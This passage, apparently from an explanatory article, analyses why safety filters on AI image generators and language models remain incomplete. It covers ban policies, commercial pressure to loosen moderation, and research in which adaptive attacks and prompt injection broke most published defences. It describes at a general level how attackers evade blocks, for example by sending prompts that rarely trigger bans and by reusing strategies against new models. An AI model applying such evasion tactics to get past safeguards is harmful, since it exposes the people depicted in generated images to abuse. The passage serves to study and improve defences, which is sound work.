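Bans can work well against someone with only one account, but anyone who can keep opening new ones will eventually succeed, so the protection depends on how much money or effort a new account takes. If each account required a $20 subscription, a success would cost about $50 on average at b = 5% and $316 at b = 50%. If accounts are free, each ban adds a few minutes of typing. Requiring a phone number or payment card makes new accounts harder to get, but it also makes signing up harder for honest users. Stolen keys, like those that Storm-2139 used, let attackers in without opening accounts at all.

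The last column shows why a company can't just ban people after half of all failures. Banning an account after a set number of blocked requests works better than banning at random after each one. If the service bans an account at its fifth block, the honest user in the example has about a 5% chance of being banned within 200 requests. An attacker whose every failure counts as a block has a 15% chance of succeeding before the ban. To hold the attacker to 15% with random bans, b would have to be about 19%, and the service would ban 31% of such honest users.

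This rule has a weakness too, because many failed attempts don't trigger a block. The service may return a harmless picture instead. An attacker who triggers a block with only one prompt in ten could send about 50 prompts before the fifth block, which gives an 81% chance of success. The discreet questions in the experiment by Glukhov and colleagues would be harder still to catch this way. Companies would need to look for patterns across requests, such as many variations on one scene, even when no single request looks bad enough to block.

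### Who pays for a miss

A developer could make most of these attacks harder by blocking more requests, as the tests with a stricter filter on FLUX.2 showed. But companies have a commercial reason not to go that far, because people who want ordinary pictures may leave a service that keeps refusing them. OpenAI lets programmers who use its GPT-Image models choose between its standard moderation and a "low" setting, which Kharlapenko and colleagues describe as much more permissive. This suggests that some customers find the standard setting too strict.

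The person harmed by a picture is often not a customer. In the earlier example of two thresholds, the stricter one was worth choosing only if a miss did at least 884 times as much harm as a wrongful block. If the company bears all the harm from a wrongful block but only a tenth of the harm from a miss, it will choose the stricter threshold only if a miss does at least 8,840 times as much harm. Fines, lawsuits and bad publicity raise the company's share of the harm, which may be why xAI restricted Grok after public pressure.

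Commercial pressure also leads companies to release new models often, and each release starts a new search for weaknesses. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that companies often block human-written prompts that used to work. But a strategy that worked on one model can be the starting point for a search against another. The developer has to retest every old safeguard and cover any new capabilities.

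Open-weight models limit what safeguards on hosted services can achieve, because an attacker has no reason to spend more effort bypassing a safeguard than it would take to make the same picture with an unfiltered model. The surge on X suggests that many people won't go to the trouble of running an unfiltered model, but a company may still cite such models as an argument for leaving its own filters loose.

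### Why incomplete filters still differ

Mathematics alone doesn't seem to explain the failures, because some services are much easier to attack than others. Attacks succeeded far more often on Leonardo.ai than on GPT-Image-2, although the theorem applies equally to both. Filters on the same service also block some categories more reliably than others, as GPT-Image-2's did with nudity.

A service can come close to complete control if it restricts its users enough. In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues discuss a system that accepts only approved inputs. A drawing app for small children could limit users to 50 animals, 40 places and 10 styles, and its developer could test all 20,000 combinations before release. A general image generator has far too many combinations to test, and limiting it this way would take away most of what customers pay for.

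*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models using adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to each defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported success rates near zero for attackers, usually after testing with fixed lists of known attacks. The adaptive attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. For one defence, the attackers' success rate was 96%, compared with the 2% originally reported.

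Four of the 12 defences were filters. Three let through more than 90% of the attacks and the fourth let through 71%. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded on every task in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded on 69%.

These rates don't predict how often an image service will fail. The researchers gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they were testing whether a defence could fail, not how much an attack would cost. The automated attack on the filters also received their confidence scores, which an image service's customers normally don't see. Many of the tests concerned prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and none involved generating pictures. Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping filters as one part of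 a defence, since they stop some unskilled and opportunistic attackers.

They found that defences trained on a fixed collection of attacks did not resist new ones. Earlier research on image classifiers had reached the same conclusion. In that research, training helped when it searched for new attacks as it went along, but it protected only against the types of attack included in the search. Adding last month's successful prompts to the training data is therefore likely to stop those prompts and close variants, but not much else.

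Rando and colleagues describe another way developers can overestimate a filter. If the filter and the judge are similar models, they may miss the same attacks, giving the filter a nearly perfect score. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but think security against the strongest attacker has barely improved. They also warn that although secret and constantly changing layers of defence protect users, they make it hard for outsiders to find out how well any layer works.

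They propose studying narrower problems that have a measurable answer. For an image editor, a developer could test whether anyone can remove the clothing from a photograph of a consenting adult volunteer within 200 written prompts. The testers would know how the filter works and could change their approach after every failure. The developer would fix the weaknesses they found and then bring in new testers. If the typical number of prompts needed to succeed rose from 10 to 100, the filter would still be incomplete, but attacks would take more effort and the company would have many more chances to notice them.
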